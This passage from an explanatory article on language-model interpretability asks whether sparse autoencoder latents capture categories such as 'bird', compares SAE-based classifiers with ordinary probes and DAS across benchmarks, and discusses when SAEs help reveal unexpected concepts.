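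Liu and Deng also ablated latents whose decoders matched a coherent group of words. They compared each one with a control latent that had no such match but fired at the same position and had a similar size. Across layers of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the chosen latent changed the logit of its top word more than ablating the control did in 88 to 100 percent of pairs. They used the prompts that activated each latent most strongly, so the effects may be smaller on other prompts.

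If the latent represents membership, ablating it should lower the logit of "bird" after "A penguin is a kind of" about as much as after "A robin is a kind of". The ablation should have little effect on the logit of "mammal" after "A bat is a kind of". If the effect is large for robins and small for penguins, the latent may represent typical birds. But a small effect for both would not prove that the model doesn't use the latent, because another part of the model could supply the same information.

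Experimenters can also combine steering with the property-inheritance task. They would introduce a dax without saying what it is, raise the "bird" latent on that word, and state that birds have the T9 hormone. If the latent encodes membership, raising it should make the model more likely to say that the dax has the hormone. It should not have this effect when the text says instead that fish have the hormone, or only that nests contain it.

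### Whether an ordinary probe would do better

An experimenter with a list of birds could train a probe without using an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on 113 tasks, using a method they call the "quiver of arrows". For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary classifiers. They then added a classifier built on SAE latents to the options and checked whether the chosen classifier did better on new data. With plenty of balanced examples, they chose the SAE classifier in 14 tasks, but average performance fell slightly. Adding it did not improve average performance when examples were few or the classes were unbalanced, and the SAE classifier did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong.

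The result also depends on how hard researchers try to improve the ordinary classifiers they compare with SAE classifiers. When both used only the last token of each text, SAE classifiers did better in 2.2 percent of tasks. That share rose to 19.6 percent when SAE classifiers could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, then fell to 8.7 percent when the ordinary classifiers could also combine tokens.

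Results that seem to favour SAEs often compare them with something weaker than an ordinary probe, which can use the whole activation. For example, *SAEBench* found that probes on a few latents beat probes on the same number of individual entries of the activation. This supports using latents instead of individual entries when the classifier can have only a few inputs. *SAEBench* also reports that other methods beat SAEs on several of its tasks.

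Newer designs have not clearly changed this. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces an SAE that beat existing ones on the probing tasks in *SAEBench*, but only marginally on the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues. The larger collection also gives more reliable results. Chanin ran both sets of tasks repeatedly on the same SAE, using one latent per task. A difference in accuracy of 0.004 between two SAEs was large enough to be reliable on the 113 tasks, compared with 0.035 on the five in *SAEBench*.

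Supervised methods are also better at locating what a model uses. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) compared interpretability methods in the *MIB* benchmark and found that DAS was best at locating variables that affect a model's answers, while SAE latents were no better than neurons. Methods with non-linear components improved substantially in a later competition based on the benchmark, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). For a relation such as "is a kind of", DAS is therefore a more natural starting point than searching through latents.

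Kantamneni and colleagues don't reject SAEs altogether, noting that probing is only a stand-in for usefulness and that even a perfect list of a model's features might give a classifier just a small advantage.

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are best at finding concepts nobody has named. Their example is a model writing a rhyming couplet, where a "rabbit" latent was active before the model started the line that ended with "rabbit". Researchers could then test whether the model had planned the rhyme. A latent for all animals would have been less useful, so the narrow latents that make it hard to find a general category can be an advantage here.

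Ordinary probes can sometimes make the same discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE latent to discover that computer-written texts in one dataset usually ended with a full stop, while human ones more often ended with a space. When they applied an ordinary probe to 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation. But they had already used the SAE to find this flaw in the dataset, and the probe needed texts labelled as human or computer-written.

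In another dataset, where the task was to recognise grammatical sentences, many of the labels were wrong. A single latent and an ordinary probe were about equally accurate overall, but the latent was right much more often on the mislabelled sentences. This is probably because a classifier with one input has limited ability to fit labelling errors. A "bird" latent could help in the same way if a word list contained mistakes.

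For a familiar category such as "bird", a probe trained on examples that include penguins, bats and nests is a better detector than an SAE latent. But an SAE may reveal a grouping that researchers hadn't thought to look for, such as a latent for swimming animals that includes penguins and seals. Peng and colleagues argue that an imperfect latent is acceptable for this purpose, because researchers can then label data for the new concept and test it without the SAE. Such a test doesn't show what the latent itself represents.
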